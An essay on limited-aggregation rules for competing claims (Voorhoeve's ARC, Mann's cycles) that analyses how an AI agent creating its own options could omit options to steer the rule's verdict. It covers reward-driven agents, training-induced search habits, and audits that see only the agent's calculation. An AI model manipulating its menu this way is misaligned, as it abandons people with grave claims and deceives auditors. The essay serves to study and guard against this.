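# How agents that create their own options can manipulate menu-dependent rules about competing claims

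## Rules about competing claims, and why they depend on the options available

When an agent cannot help everyone who needs its help, philosophers say that those people have competing claims, and they have proposed rules for weighing these claims. Some of these rules forbid letting a great many trivial claims outweigh one person's grave claim. Under several of them, whether a claim counts at all depends on what else the agent could do. An agent that can invent, drop or repackage its own options can therefore change what such a rule requires, and can sometimes remove the protection that made the rule attractive.

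Much of the discussion concerns two rescue cases. In the first, a rescuer can either save one person from death or spare some number of other people a mild headache. Many people judge that the rescuer should save the life, however many headaches the others would suffer. In the second, the others face a serious injury such as paralysis. Saving the life may seem clearly right if two people would be paralysed, but many people would switch if a thousand would be. A rule that fits the judgements in both cases has to let serious injuries, but not mild headaches, add up to outweigh a death.

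### Three ways of counting claims

In this literature, a claim is a person's call on the agent's help. Its strength depends on how much she stands to gain from that help and how badly off she would be without it.

On full aggregation, the agent adds up the strengths of the claims on each side and helps the side with the larger total, so enough headaches outweigh a death. Utilitarianism implies this, as do theories that give finite extra weight to the worse off. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) consider an ailment so mild that, for an otherwise healthy person, each year with it is as bad as losing a thousandth of a year in good health. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, about a thousand people who have it from age 20 to age 80 weigh as much as one person who dies at 20 and would otherwise have lived to 80 in good health. A Norwegian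 committee on health priorities proposed giving extra weight to people with large burdens, which raises the number to about three thousand but still allows enough people with the mild ailment to outweigh the death.

Under non-aggregation, the agent satisfies the strongest individual claim, however many weaker claims compete with it. This protects whoever has the most at stake, but it also means that preventing one death takes priority over preventing any number of cases of paralysis, which many people reject.

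Limited aggregation lies between them. It lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if they are relevant to it, meaning close enough in strength. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) calls the leading form of this idea the Relevance View, and *Is close enough good enough?* (Brown 2020) calls it the Close Enough View. T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm defended versions of it in the 1990s. Limited aggregation protects an individual less than non-aggregation does. A dying person can lose out to a hundred people who face paralysis, but never to people with headaches, however many there are.

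All three are views about whom to help. As Tomlin points out, someone could think the rescuer should cure a vast number of headaches rather than save one life, and still deny that anyone may kill a person to cure the headaches.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, set out the version that much of the later debate starts from, Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, still calls it pathbreaking, while arguing that it needs a different account of moral reasons once an agent has three or more options. ARC has five clauses:

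1. A person has a claim if her well-being is at stake in the choice. Someone for whom nothing is at stake has no claim.
2. People's claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the lower the level of well-being from which she would gain it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
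5. The agent should add up the relevant claims that each option would satisfy, weighting each by its strength, and choose the option with the greatest sum.

A person has a claim only if something is at stake for her, so claims already depend on what the agent can do. A patient whom nobody can help has no claim in this sense, however ill she is, because no available option would leave her better off than another.

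A cut-off for relevance needs a rationale, or it could look like a device for getting the headache case right. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases one on two ways of treating people as equals, both taken from Thomas Nagel. The first gives everyone's well-being equal value, so satisfying a hundred claims of a given strength matters a hundred times as much as satisfying one. The second respects the separateness of people's lives by requiring the agent to compare each person's claim with each competing claim, one to one. In these comparisons the stronger claim always wins. ARC lets the agent follow the sum, provided that the result is not too far from the one-to-one verdict.

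How much weaker a claim can be before it becomes irrelevant depends on how much concern for herself morality permits a person to have. Suppose someone faces paraplegia and owns the only resources that could prevent it, but the same resources would cure a stranger's terminal illness. Giving them up would be admirable, but she may keep them for herself, so her claim is relevant to the stranger's claim to be saved. Someone about to get a headache may not put her own comfort ahead of a stranger's life, so her claim is irrelevant. Adding more people with headaches changes nothing, since each of them, considered alone, ought to agree that the life comes first.

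John Halstead has objected that one can always modify the two approaches to produce the judgements one wants, and that without an independent justification the result is ad hoc. Voorhoeve answers that in moral theory, principles normally support judgements about cases, and those judgements also support principles. That seems a fair reply to the ad hoc charge. It is less helpful to anyone who has to write the rule down for an agent, because people rely on their intuitions about cases to decide how much self-concern is permissible, and those intuitions do not give a precise amount.

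The rationale concerns whether a person may put her claim ahead of *the strongest competing claim*, and which claim that is depends on what the agent could do instead. Sensitivity to the available options is therefore part of the moral idea behind ARC, and an engineer could not remove it as a flaw in the wording and keep the rest.

Some evidence suggests that the judgements behind ARC are common, at least among people who study philosophy. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. They were asked whether any number of paraplegias, and whether any number of headaches, could take priority over a young adult's life. 63.9 per cent answered yes for paraplegias and no for headaches. Among the theories he compares, only ARC fits this pattern. Another 31.2 per cent answered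 no to both questions, 4.1 per cent answered yes to both, and 0.8 per cent answered no for paraplegias and yes for headaches. Voorhoeve warns that the sample does not represent the general population, and probably not even philosophers, since people interested in aggregation were more likely to be in it.

A later survey of a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom gave less clear results. Every theory described so far requires giving priority to the more severe condition when the two groups are the same size, but Luptakova and Voorhoeve were surprised to find that 44 per cent of respondents did not always do so. Among the rest, more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation, and a fifth gave answers that fit its main rival, full aggregation. Firm support for limited aggregation may therefore amount to little more than a quarter of everyone surveyed.

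Neither survey's results distinguish ARC from all related views. Another kind of limited aggregation draws an absolute line at some level of well-being and gives any gain below the line priority over any gain above it. Such a view can give the same answers about paraplegia and headaches, and it avoids much of the difficulty described below because its line doesn't depend on the agent's options. However, it also implies that the tiniest improvement for one person below the line takes priority over any improvement for any number of people above it. Dutch health policy also uses a fixed line, but a milder one. The Netherlands' healthcare institute holds that an illness that takes away less than a tenth of a healthy year per year gives a person no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment instead.

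Voorhoeve deliberately limited ARC to simple cases. The agent knows what each option will do, the harms have natural causes, each person ends up with either the best or the worst outcome possible for her, and the claims in favour of any one option are either all relevant or all irrelevant. These limits are sensible for isolating a principle, but an agent that designs its own options has no reason to create only options that meet them.

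### Three options in a cycle

With only two options ARC behaves well. The difficulty starts with a third, and Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, gives a compact example. An agent can choose exactly one of the following:

- A: save one person from death.
- B: save 100 people from serious injury.
- C: save 1,000,000 people from headaches.

Mann does not assign numbers to the strength of claims, but for illustration, suppose a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against serious injury has strength 10, and a claim against a headache has strength 0.1. Injuries are relevant to death and headaches are relevant to injuries, but headaches are not relevant to death. One cut-off with this effect admits only claims at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest competing claim, because a headache claim is a hundredth as strong as an injury claim but only a thousandth as strong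 as a claim against death. The argument does not depend on these exact values.

| Menu | Relevant strength under A | Relevant strength under B | Relevant strength under C | ARC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 1,000 | not available | B |
| B and C | not available | 1,000 | 100,000 | C |
| A and C | 100 | not available | 0 | A |
| A, B and C | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | B |

The menu is the set of options from which the agent chooses. When the menu has only two options, B beats A because 100 injuries at strength 10 total 1,000, against 100 for the life. C beats B because a million headaches at strength 0.1 total 100,000. But A beats C because headaches count for nothing against a death. These results form a cycle in which each option loses to another.

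One might object to the step from B to C. If someone is not permitted to avoid a headache of her own rather than save a stranger from a serious injury, then Voorhoeve's test makes headaches irrelevant to injuries, and this cycle breaks. Mann replies that the example is easy to rebuild. One can weaken the claim under A, strengthen the claims under C, or insert further options between them until each kind of claim is relevant to the next one up. Voorhoeve uses a severed finger, which he assumes to be relevant to paraplegia but irrelevant to death. The only way to rule out every such chain is to divide claims into categories so that no number of claims just below a boundary could outweigh one just above it, even when the two are almost indistinguishable. Mann doubts that such a theory would still be a version of the Relevance View.

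Cycles also occur outside the ethics of rescue. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) take a definition of harm that other researchers proposed for AI systems that guide decisions, and apply it to three tuberculosis treatments. By this definition, when the treatments are compared in pairs, the second is less harmful than the first and the third is less harmful than the second, yet the third is more harmful than the first. They prefer a definition based on expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. The corresponding change for competing claims would be a return to full aggregation, which would let the headaches outweigh the life.

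### Menu-dependence

When B and C from the table are the only options, ARC selects C. When A is also available, ARC selects B, even though the agent does not choose A and the injuries and headaches are the same as before. A rule is menu-dependent if adding or removing a third option can change its verdict between the other two.

Economists and decision theorists usually regard this as a defect because it violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option the agent should choose from a menu should still be its choice when other options are removed. Under ARC, the agent should choose B from the menu of three, but not once A is removed, even though it was not going to choose A anyway. Full aggregation and non-aggregation both satisfy the principle in this example, because under full aggregation the agent picks C whenever it is available, and under non-aggregation it picks A if it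 can and B otherwise.

Defenders of ARC reply that curing headaches when one could have saved a life is a morally different act from curing headaches when nobody's life was at stake, so the agent has not reversed its ranking of the same two acts. Tomlin finds the reply convincing and adds that utilitarians need it too. Suppose a utilitarian must give some good to Ada, Ben or Cleo. Everyone else would be happiest if Ada got it, then Ben, then Cleo, but Cleo would be so miserable at losing to Ada in particular that her misery outweighs the others' preference for Ada over Cleo. When choosing between only two of them, the utilitarian should therefore favour Ada over Ben, Ben over Cleo, and Cleo over Ada. To avoid this cycle, the utilitarian has to treat "giving it to Ada and upsetting Cleo" as a different option from "giving it to Ada instead of Ben".

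This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not make the rule harder to manipulate, and arguably it shows how the rule can be manipulated. If what an act amounts to depends partly on the agent's other options, then an agent that can influence those options can also influence what its acts amount to.

A claim's relevance can depend on the menu in two ways, which Mann calls global and binary relevance. With global relevance, the agent decides which claims are relevant once for the whole menu, by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim under any option. A single life that the agent could save under A therefore removes the headaches from the entire decision, including the comparison between B and C. Mann reads Voorhoeve's treatment of larger menus this way, and it produces the last row of the table. With binary relevance, the agent decides separately for each pair of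 options, so the headaches do not count in favour of C against A but still count in full in favour of C against B.

Under binary relevance, adding or removing A can't affect how B compares with C. But the comparisons again form a cycle, so when all three options are on the menu, each loses to another and the agent needs a further rule for choosing among them. No such rule can restore contraction consistency, because whichever option the agent chooses, another beats it one to one, and the agent would have to choose that other option if only those two were available. Any rule that follows ARC in two-option choices and selects something from this cycle is therefore menu-dependent, so moving from global to binary relevance changes where a third option matters without ensuring that it never does.

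### Which menu the rule applies to

Philosophers stipulate the options in their examples, so they rarely have to ask where a menu came from. An agent in the world has to generate its options before it can compare them. Its feasible menu contains everything it could do, and its considered menu contains only the options it generates and compares. Suppose A, B and C are all feasible but the agent considers only B and C. ARC with global relevance requires the agent to prevent the injuries when applied to the feasible menu, but to cure the headaches when applied to the considered menu. This is because neither B nor C would help the dying person, so she has no claim in the second calculation.

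The closest discussion of this problem in the literature began with an objection to ARC that Alastair Norcross, Derek Parfit and Halstead have each raised in some form. An agent knows that it can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, but does not know whether it could instead save one person from death. Under ARC, it should help the thousand if it could save the one person, and the billion if it could not. It therefore has reason to go to some trouble to find out whether it could save her, even though it will not save her in either case. The critics find this absurd, but Voorhoeve defends it as part of what respect for the dying person requires.

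That answer means ARC must use the feasible menu, and the agent has a duty to search for options it does not expect to choose. But the agent in Voorhoeve's example is only ignorant and has nothing to gain from leaving the question open. Neither Voorhoeve nor Mann considers an agent that prefers one verdict to another and also controls how hard it searches.

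## What would lead an agent to shape its own options

An agent whose only aim is to choose what ARC requires has no reason to prefer one menu to another, because it can comply equally well with any of them. A menu-dependent rule lets an agent change a verdict by changing the menu, but the agent also needs a reason to want a different verdict. Similarly, many voting systems let a party change how the other candidates rank by entering an extra one, but the party does this because it wants a particular candidate to win. An extra candidate can also change an election result without anyone intending it, just as an extra or missing option can change a verdict.

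An agent can come to shape its own menu in three ways. It may have another goal that a different menu would serve, it may maximize the score that the rule produces, or it may search for options in a way that regularly misses some. Whoever specifies the rule has to distinguish between these, because removing the first two motives would not correct the way the agent searches.

### Another goal

Suppose a health service rewards an agent for the number of people it helps and requires every choice it makes to comply with ARC. The agent faces Mann's three options: A saves one life, B prevents 100 serious injuries, and C prevents a million headaches. Its reward favours C, but ARC requires B as long as A is available. If A is removed from the menu, the agent can help 999,900 more people without breaking the rule. Mann does not discuss such an agent.

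The loophole exists because the requirement covers the choice among options but not the steps that produce them. The other goal doesn't have to be bad. A utilitarian agent that must obey ARC would have the same reason to get rid of A, because it holds that the headaches outweigh the life. If ARC already required C, neither agent would change the menu.

### The rule's own score

An engineer might use the sum that ARC compares across options as the agent's reward. On a fixed menu this does no harm, because the option with the highest reward is the one that ARC requires. It becomes a problem when the agent can influence which menu it will face and compares the sums it could get on each.

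This example uses the previous section's illustrative strengths, 100 for a claim against death and 0.1 for a claim against a headache, and assumes the agent can always do nothing. When A and C are both available, ARC requires A and the agent scores 100. If A becomes unavailable, the headaches count, and curing them scores 100,000. Losing the chance to save the life therefore gains the agent 99,900 points, as much as it would earn by saving 999 lives.

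| Rule used as a score | Best score with A and C | Best score with A gone | Gain from losing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 100 | 100,000 | 99,900 |
| Full aggregation | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Non-aggregation (strongest claim satisfied) | 100 | 0.1 | −99.9 |

Under the other two rules, the agent gains nothing by losing an option. As long as the strengths of the claims stay fixed, each option's score doesn't depend on the other options, so removing one can't raise the best score. Under ARC, however, removing A raises C's score from 0 to 100,000.

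Voorhoeve is not committed to any of this, because his rule compares options within a menu and gives no reason to want a larger sum as such. The mistake would be the engineer's, but it is easy to make because reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total reward, including reward that results from having changed its own options earlier. The same score also means that the agent gains when people come to need help that it can give, since a situation in which nobody needs help scores zero.

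Giving the agent a reward of 1 for choosing what ARC requires and 0 for anything else would remove the incentive in the table, since the agent would earn 1 on either menu. But an agent that sometimes makes mistakes would still have a reason to prefer menus on which the right answer is easy to find.

### Habits of search

An agent with no stake in the verdict may still omit options. Random omissions will not consistently disadvantage the same people. But if the agent regularly misses the kind of option that would help those with the strongest claims, ARC will yield the same verdicts as if the agent had hidden those options on purpose.

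Many artificial agents produce their considered menus by having a language model propose actions. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model writes plausible alternatives to something a person has done, with 20 runs for each combination of scenario and experimental condition. The prompt contains the question at issue and the background information, so changing either can change which alternatives appear. Similarly, an agent that asks how to relieve the most symptoms will probably collect different options than an agent that asks who is in the most danger.

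Other agents prune a tree of possible actions before searching it. *SCOUT* (2026) presents a planner for scenes in which some objects block the way to a target. A language model selects the objects worth moving and a direction for each, so the tree search examines only a small set of moves. In case the language model leaves out a useful object or direction, the planner also includes a few fallback moves, computed from the layout of the scene without the language model.

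A limit on planning depth can also remove options, regardless of the strength of the claims they would satisfy. If curing the headaches takes one step and saving the life takes six, an agent that plans four steps ahead will find only the option of curing the headaches.

Finally, an agent may misread its instructions. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) imagine a user who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature. The AI understands "economics" more broadly than the user does and recommends a paper from a political science journal. So a misreading can add options the user never offered, as well as leave some out.

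Training can give an agent a habit that has the same effect as a motive. If developers train an agent on the score described above, search habits that happen to miss A will earn more reward, and training will strengthen them. The agent could end up regularly missing A without ever having compared two menus.

### What language models propose and overlook

Nobody appears to have tested an agent that follows ARC or any other rule about competing claims. The experiments described here concern how models tend to search, and none shows a model changing its menu to get a verdict it prefers.

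The study closest to moral choice is *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, a compromise and an option that reframes the conflict. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered the results. Human judges and 15 language models then chose among all four options. The human judges picked an added option about equally often whether people (60.4 per cent) or GPT-5 (62.2 per cent) had written it. The language models picked one 41.0 per cent of the time when people had written it and 82.0 per cent when GPT-5 had.

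The other models showed nearly as large a gap as GPT-5, so GPT-5's preference for its own writing cannot fully explain the gap. The two sets of additions belong to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues do not claim that authorship caused the gap, although it is striking that the human judges showed almost none. If the gap is real, an agent that writes its own menu will unintentionally tend to write options that it then chooses.

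They also compared human-written alternatives with those of three models. Evaluators generally preferred the models' alternatives, but better-constructed alternatives tended to be less feasible in practice. Infeasible options can be especially harmful under ARC. If the agent wrongly believes that it could save someone's life, it will credit her with a claim she does not have, and that claim may make other people's claims irrelevant.

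Models also overlook options they have already been given. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports on simulated markets in which AI assistants order meals or hire contractors for customers. Each assistant received between three and a hundred search results, but every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many it saw. In a separate test of the order in which offers arrived, models accepted the first one 60 to 100 per cent of the time. That habit would be a serious fault in an agent that follows ARC, because such an agent cannot tell which claims are relevant until it knows the strongest claim competing with them.

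In one restaurant market, lengthening the list from three results to a hundred reduced customers' welfare by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Sonnet-4. Simply telling an agent to consider more options may therefore make its choices worse.

Asking a model for options many times may also achieve less than expected. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can describe a spread of answers, but separate calls to it do not reproduce that spread. It traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. The paper studies models that stand in for survey respondents, but if the result carries over to proposing actions, 20 requests to one model are far less useful than 20 independent searches.

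Weaker evidence suggests that models think of attractive possibilities first. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. However, 28 of the 36 first numbers, each averaged over ten runs, were between 2 and 5, including 3.7 for the calories in a day. GPT-4 may simply have tended to name a small number whatever the question.

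### Whether an added option changes a model's choice

A language model might also help apply the rule, for example by estimating how well off each person would be under each option. If an extra option changes those estimates, the menu affects the verdict both through ARC and through the model's estimates.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, then chose again after the researchers added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Their index of independence is 2/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the factor by which the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other rose or fell. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma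 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503.

The models' rankings of the portfolios stayed fairly stable, so the shift in odds would change a choice only when two portfolios were close. This is less reassuring for ARC than for choosing investments, because under ARC an error in the estimated strengths can change the verdict even if the model ranks every claim correctly.

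Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a much larger test on Jev, an online model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls, mostly asking Jev to sort customers' requests and news articles into categories. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. On the banking requests, Jev's top answer differed in 5 to 6 per cent of cases after most additions, and in 15 per cent after the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

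The direction of the effect varies between experiments. In Jev, an option that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and found that an inferior candidate made a superior one more appealing, even when the prompt warned against this. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) found both patterns and two others in GPT models. Designers therefore cannot use one fixed adjustment to correct for added options.

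When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the effect almost vanished, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. An agent could use separate questions to estimate how a person would fare under a given option, but not to decide which claims are relevant, because ARC requires it to compare claims across options.

The researchers wrote the menus in all these experiments, so the results show how models react to an added option but give no evidence that a model would add one to influence its own choice.

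### What an agent's choices reveal about its menu

Kops and Tsakas offer a formal model of an AI that may misread its menu. The AI receives a menu *S*, replaces it with an interpreted menu *I*(*S*), and picks the option in *I*(*S*) that comes highest in a fixed ranking. The interpreted menu may omit options that are in *S* and include options that are not. The model imposes one condition, monotonicity, which requires that if every option in *S* is also in *T*, then every option in *I*(*S*) is also in *I*(*T*). So if the AI considers an option when given a short menu, it must still consider that option when more are added.

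Kops and Tsakas regard this as the minimum that training should achieve. Most of the assistants in *Magentic Marketplace* probably fall short of it, because they contact only a few businesses no matter how long the list is, and so overlook some businesses that they would have contacted if the list were shorter.

Under monotonicity, an observer can infer part of the AI's ranking. If the AI chooses *y* from a small menu and *x* from a larger menu that contains the small one, it must have noticed *y* both times, so it ranks *x* above *y*. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of choices fits their model exactly when these inferences never form a loop. Choices that fit the model may still not reveal the whole ranking, so an AI's recommendations can suit a user even if its ranking differs from hers.

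Under the stricter condition that *I*(*S*) lies within *I*(*T*) only when *S* lies within *T*, an observer can recover the whole ranking, but the AI may still choose something that was not on the menu. If, in addition, interpreting an interpreted menu changes nothing, the AI must be reading every menu correctly. Its choices then pass a standard test of rationality: if it ever chooses *x* when *y* is available, it never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

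Kops and Tsakas do not apply the model to moral rules, but Mann's example shows what would happen if they did. An observer who compared ARC's choice from each pair of options with the menus that contain only one option would infer that the agent ranks B above A, C above B, and A above C. These rankings form a loop, so the agent fails the test even if it reads every menu correctly and follows ARC exactly.

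Kops and Tsakas prove that if the observer drops monotonicity and assumes only that the agent chooses something from the menu, every pattern of choices fits, and the observer can learn nothing from the choices about the agent's ranking. In Mann's example, an agent that ranks curing the headaches first and saving the life last, but overlooks the headaches whenever it could save the life, would make the same choices as ARC, including B from the full menu. To tell that agent from one that follows ARC, an auditor would need to know which options each agent had considered.

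## Withholding an option

An agent can change what ARC requires by leaving an option out. Suppose it could save one person from death (A), cure a million headaches (C), or do nothing. As before, a claim against death has an illustrative strength of 100, and a claim against a headache has a strength of 0.1. ARC requires A, because claims against headaches are irrelevant when they compete with a claim against death. Now suppose the agent generates only C and the option of doing nothing. The dying person will die either way, so she has nothing at stake. The people with headaches no longer compete with anyone, so all their claims count, and ARC requires C by 100,000 to 0.

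On the shorter menu, the dying person has no claim to be outweighed. The agent's record of its calculation would list a million people with headaches and nobody else, and an auditor who checked only that record would find every step correct. Harney and Khawaja (2022) argue more generally, in *How to Assess Claims in Multiple-Option Choice Sets*, that what a person can claim when two options are available settles little about what she can claim when there are more.

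Non-aggregation shares this weakness with ARC. It requires A when the menu contains A and C, but it requires C if the agent has overlooked A. No rule can save the dying person if the agent never considers saving her. Full aggregation avoids the problem only because it would let her die even with A on the menu.

How much the agent has to leave out depends on how many people have strong claims. Suppose ten people are dying and each could be saved by a separate option. Dropping nine of those options does nothing for the people with headaches, because the tenth person's claim still makes theirs irrelevant. If a claim counts only when it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor, the agent has to drop every option that would satisfy a claim more than 100 times as strong as a headache claim. A search that misses rescues at random will seldom miss all ten, but a search with limited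 planning depth could.

### Removing one option from a cycle

With a third option, the agent can change the verdict in a less obvious way, by leaving an option out. Let B be the option of preventing 100 serious injuries, each with a claim of strength 10. B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, and on the full menu ARC requires B. If the agent leaves out A, ARC requires C. If it leaves out B, ARC requires A, and if it leaves out C, ARC still requires B. An agent who controls the menu can therefore obtain any of the three outcomes while obeying the rule.

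Leaving out B removes the option that ARC would have chosen, and any rule must change its verdict when its chosen option is removed. Under full aggregation and non-aggregation, no other omission changes the verdict in this example. Under ARC, the agent can also change the verdict by leaving out A, which ARC would not have chosen anyway.

Withholding an option is harder to catch. Suppose an auditor works out that B was the right answer and then checks whether the agent considered it. The agent did, and rejected it because, under ARC, a million headaches outweigh 100 injuries when nobody's life is at stake. The fault is that another option was missing, one that neither the agent nor the auditor would have chosen.

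In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar describes a longer case, in which an agent can help only one of four groups. Without help, one person will die, more people will lose their legs, still more will lose fingers, and the largest group will have headaches. Each harm is relevant to its neighbours on this list but not to a harm two places away. Lazar does not discuss an agent that leaves options out, but such an agent could direct its help to people with less at stake. If each group is large enough to outweigh the one before it, ARC requires the agent to save the legs. If the agent omits the option of saving the dying person, ARC requires it to save the fingers. If it also omits the option of saving the legs, ARC requires it to cure the headaches.

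### Why no rule for three options can prevent this

Philosophers have proposed several ways of choosing from a cycle, but no way of doing so can make omissions harmless if it keeps ARC's verdicts on menus of two options. Suppose a rule keeps those verdicts and selects exactly one option, X, from the cycle.

1. In a cycle of three, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Let Y be the option that X beats, and let Z be the option that beats X.
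2. Remove Y. Only X and Z remain.
3. Z beats X when they are the only two options, so the rule now selects Z.
4. The verdict has moved from X to Z, although the agent removed only Y, which the rule had not selected.

The argument doesn't depend on how the rule arrived at X, so it also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. An agent can also get the rule to choose whichever option the agent wants by leaving out the one that beats it.

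Mann's own proposal shows how this works. When every option loses to another, she compares each option with the one that beats it, adds up the relevant claims in its favor, and selects the option with the highest total. A's total against B is 100, from one life. B's total against C is 1,000, from 100 injuries. C's total against A is zero, because headaches are irrelevant to a death. The agent should therefore choose B. In larger cycles, where several options may beat the same one, Mann judges each option by its worst defeat.

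Another method is to choose the option with the narrowest defeat. B beats A by 900, C beats B by 99,000, and A beats C by only 100, so this method selects C. Mann rejects it because it would have the agent cure the headaches. One could also break the cycle in favour of the strongest individual claim, which would select A. The three methods each select a different option, but an agent can change the result of any of them by leaving out a losing option.

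| Way of choosing from the cycle | Choice from A, B and C | Losing option left out | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann's rule | B | A | C |
| Narrowest defeat | C | B | A |
| Strongest individual claim | A | C | B |

The proof assumes that the rule selects a single option. Campbell Brown has proposed a rule that permits all the options in a cycle, because he thinks nothing separates them morally when each beats one option and loses to another. Mann objects that curing the headaches seems just as wrong here as when the only alternative is to save the life. Under Brown's rule, an agent that prefers C doesn't need to manipulate the menu, because it may choose C from the full one. A lottery among the three options would not help either. It might give C a one-in-three chance, but the agent could make C certain by leaving out A.

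Elections have the same weakness. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer Dana to Eli, 65 per cent prefer Eli to Fay, and 75 per cent prefer Fay to Dana. If a majority vote decides two-candidate contests, an official who can strike one name from the ballot can make any of the three win. This is a form of agenda control, the power to decide which candidates or proposals reach a vote. A candidate left off the ballot will notice and complain, but a patient may never learn that an agent could have saved her.

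### When leaving out a loser changes nothing

The proof requires a cycle. If one option beats every other in pairwise comparison, it still beats those that remain after the agent removes some of the losers. When such an option exists, a rule that always selects it is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation. Mann's rule has this property because it selects an unbeaten option if there is one and compares defeats only if there is none.

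ARC with global relevance also has the property, provided that each option would satisfy claims of only one strength. If an unbeaten option's claims were irrelevant in comparison with a rival's, the rival would have beaten it. So the unbeaten option's claims all count on the full menu, and no rival's total can be larger there than in the pairwise comparison it lost.

Global relevance can go wrong once an option satisfies claims of different strengths. In another of Mann's examples, the agent can do one of the following:

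- A: save one person from death.
- B: save 1,000 people from serious injury.
- C: save 999 people from serious injury and 1,000,000 people from headaches.

In pairwise comparisons, C beats both of the other options. It beats A by 9,990 to 100, counting only the injuries against the life, and it beats B by 109,990 to 10,000, because the headaches also count. On the full menu, however, the possibility of saving the life makes the headaches irrelevant everywhere, so B wins by 10,000 to 9,990. If the agent leaves out A, the verdict changes from B to C, even though there is no cycle and A loses to both.

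Mann uses the example to argue for binary relevance, which selects C with or without A. She finds it natural to ignore the headaches when comparing C with the life, but count them when deciding between C and B. If she is right, an agent that overlooks A in this case still does what it should. Binary relevance therefore gives an agent fewer opportunities to manipulate the verdict, and those that remain all involve cycles.

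### Whether cycles can be ruled out

Since cycles cause the trouble, a designer might try to set the cut-off for relevance to prevent them. A cycle from headaches to death needs a chain of claims between the two, with each claim relevant to the next one up. In Mann's example the chain has two steps, from headache to injury and from injury to death.

A stricter cut-off makes the chain longer without breaking it. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as its strongest competitor. A claim against death is a thousand times as strong as a claim against a headache, so the chain now takes ten steps. It starts with one person who will die, and each new group is three times as large as the previous one, with claims half as strong. Each group's total is then one and a half times the previous group's, so each group beats the one before. The last group has 59,049 people with claims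 of about 0.1, and it loses to the one person who will die because its claims are too weak to count, so the eleven options form a cycle.

The stricter cut-off makes manipulation take more work. To get ARC to favour the people with headaches, the agent would have to leave out nine of the eleven options, whereas in Mann's example it has to leave out only one. But under the stricter cut-off, no number of serious injuries at strength 10 could outweigh a death, and many people find limited aggregation attractive because it lets enough serious injuries outweigh a death.

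To break the chain completely, the designer would need the kind of boundary Mann describes, where no claim below it is relevant to any claim above it. If the boundary is at strength 1, one person with a claim of strength 1.01 takes priority over a billion people with claims of 0.99.

Voorhoeve's rationale for ARC, which ties relevance to the amount of self-concern that morality permits, makes such a boundary especially hard to defend. A boundary at 1 would require someone with a claim of 0.99 to give way to a stranger with a claim of 1.01, as if morality permitted her no extra self-concern. Suppose instead that everyone may favour her own claim over a stranger's claim that is up to 1 per cent stronger. Even this small allowance links a headache to a death in 695 steps. So a designer who accepts Voorhoeve's reason for having a cut-off will find it very difficult to avoid cycles.

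A designer who accepts the boundary could avoid cycles by having the agent add up all the claims above it first and consider those below it only to break ties. This rule ranks the options in a fixed order as long as the strengths of the claims stay fixed, so leaving out a losing option could never change the choice. The rule would still fail the dying person if the agent left out the only option that would save her.

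### Objections to a cyclic pattern of choice

Some philosophers think the effects of removing an option are a reason to give up limited aggregation altogether. Alastair Norcross imagines an agent that can save one life, save 1,000 people from losing both arms, or save 1,000,000 people from a broken leg. Suppose that morality permits all three, and that the agent sets off to save the life. A tree then falls and blocks the path to the 1,000,000 people. With two options left, saving the 1,000 people from losing their arms outweighs saving the life, so the agent is no longer permitted to save the life. Norcross finds it very strange that losing an option the agent had already passed over should make saving the life wrong.

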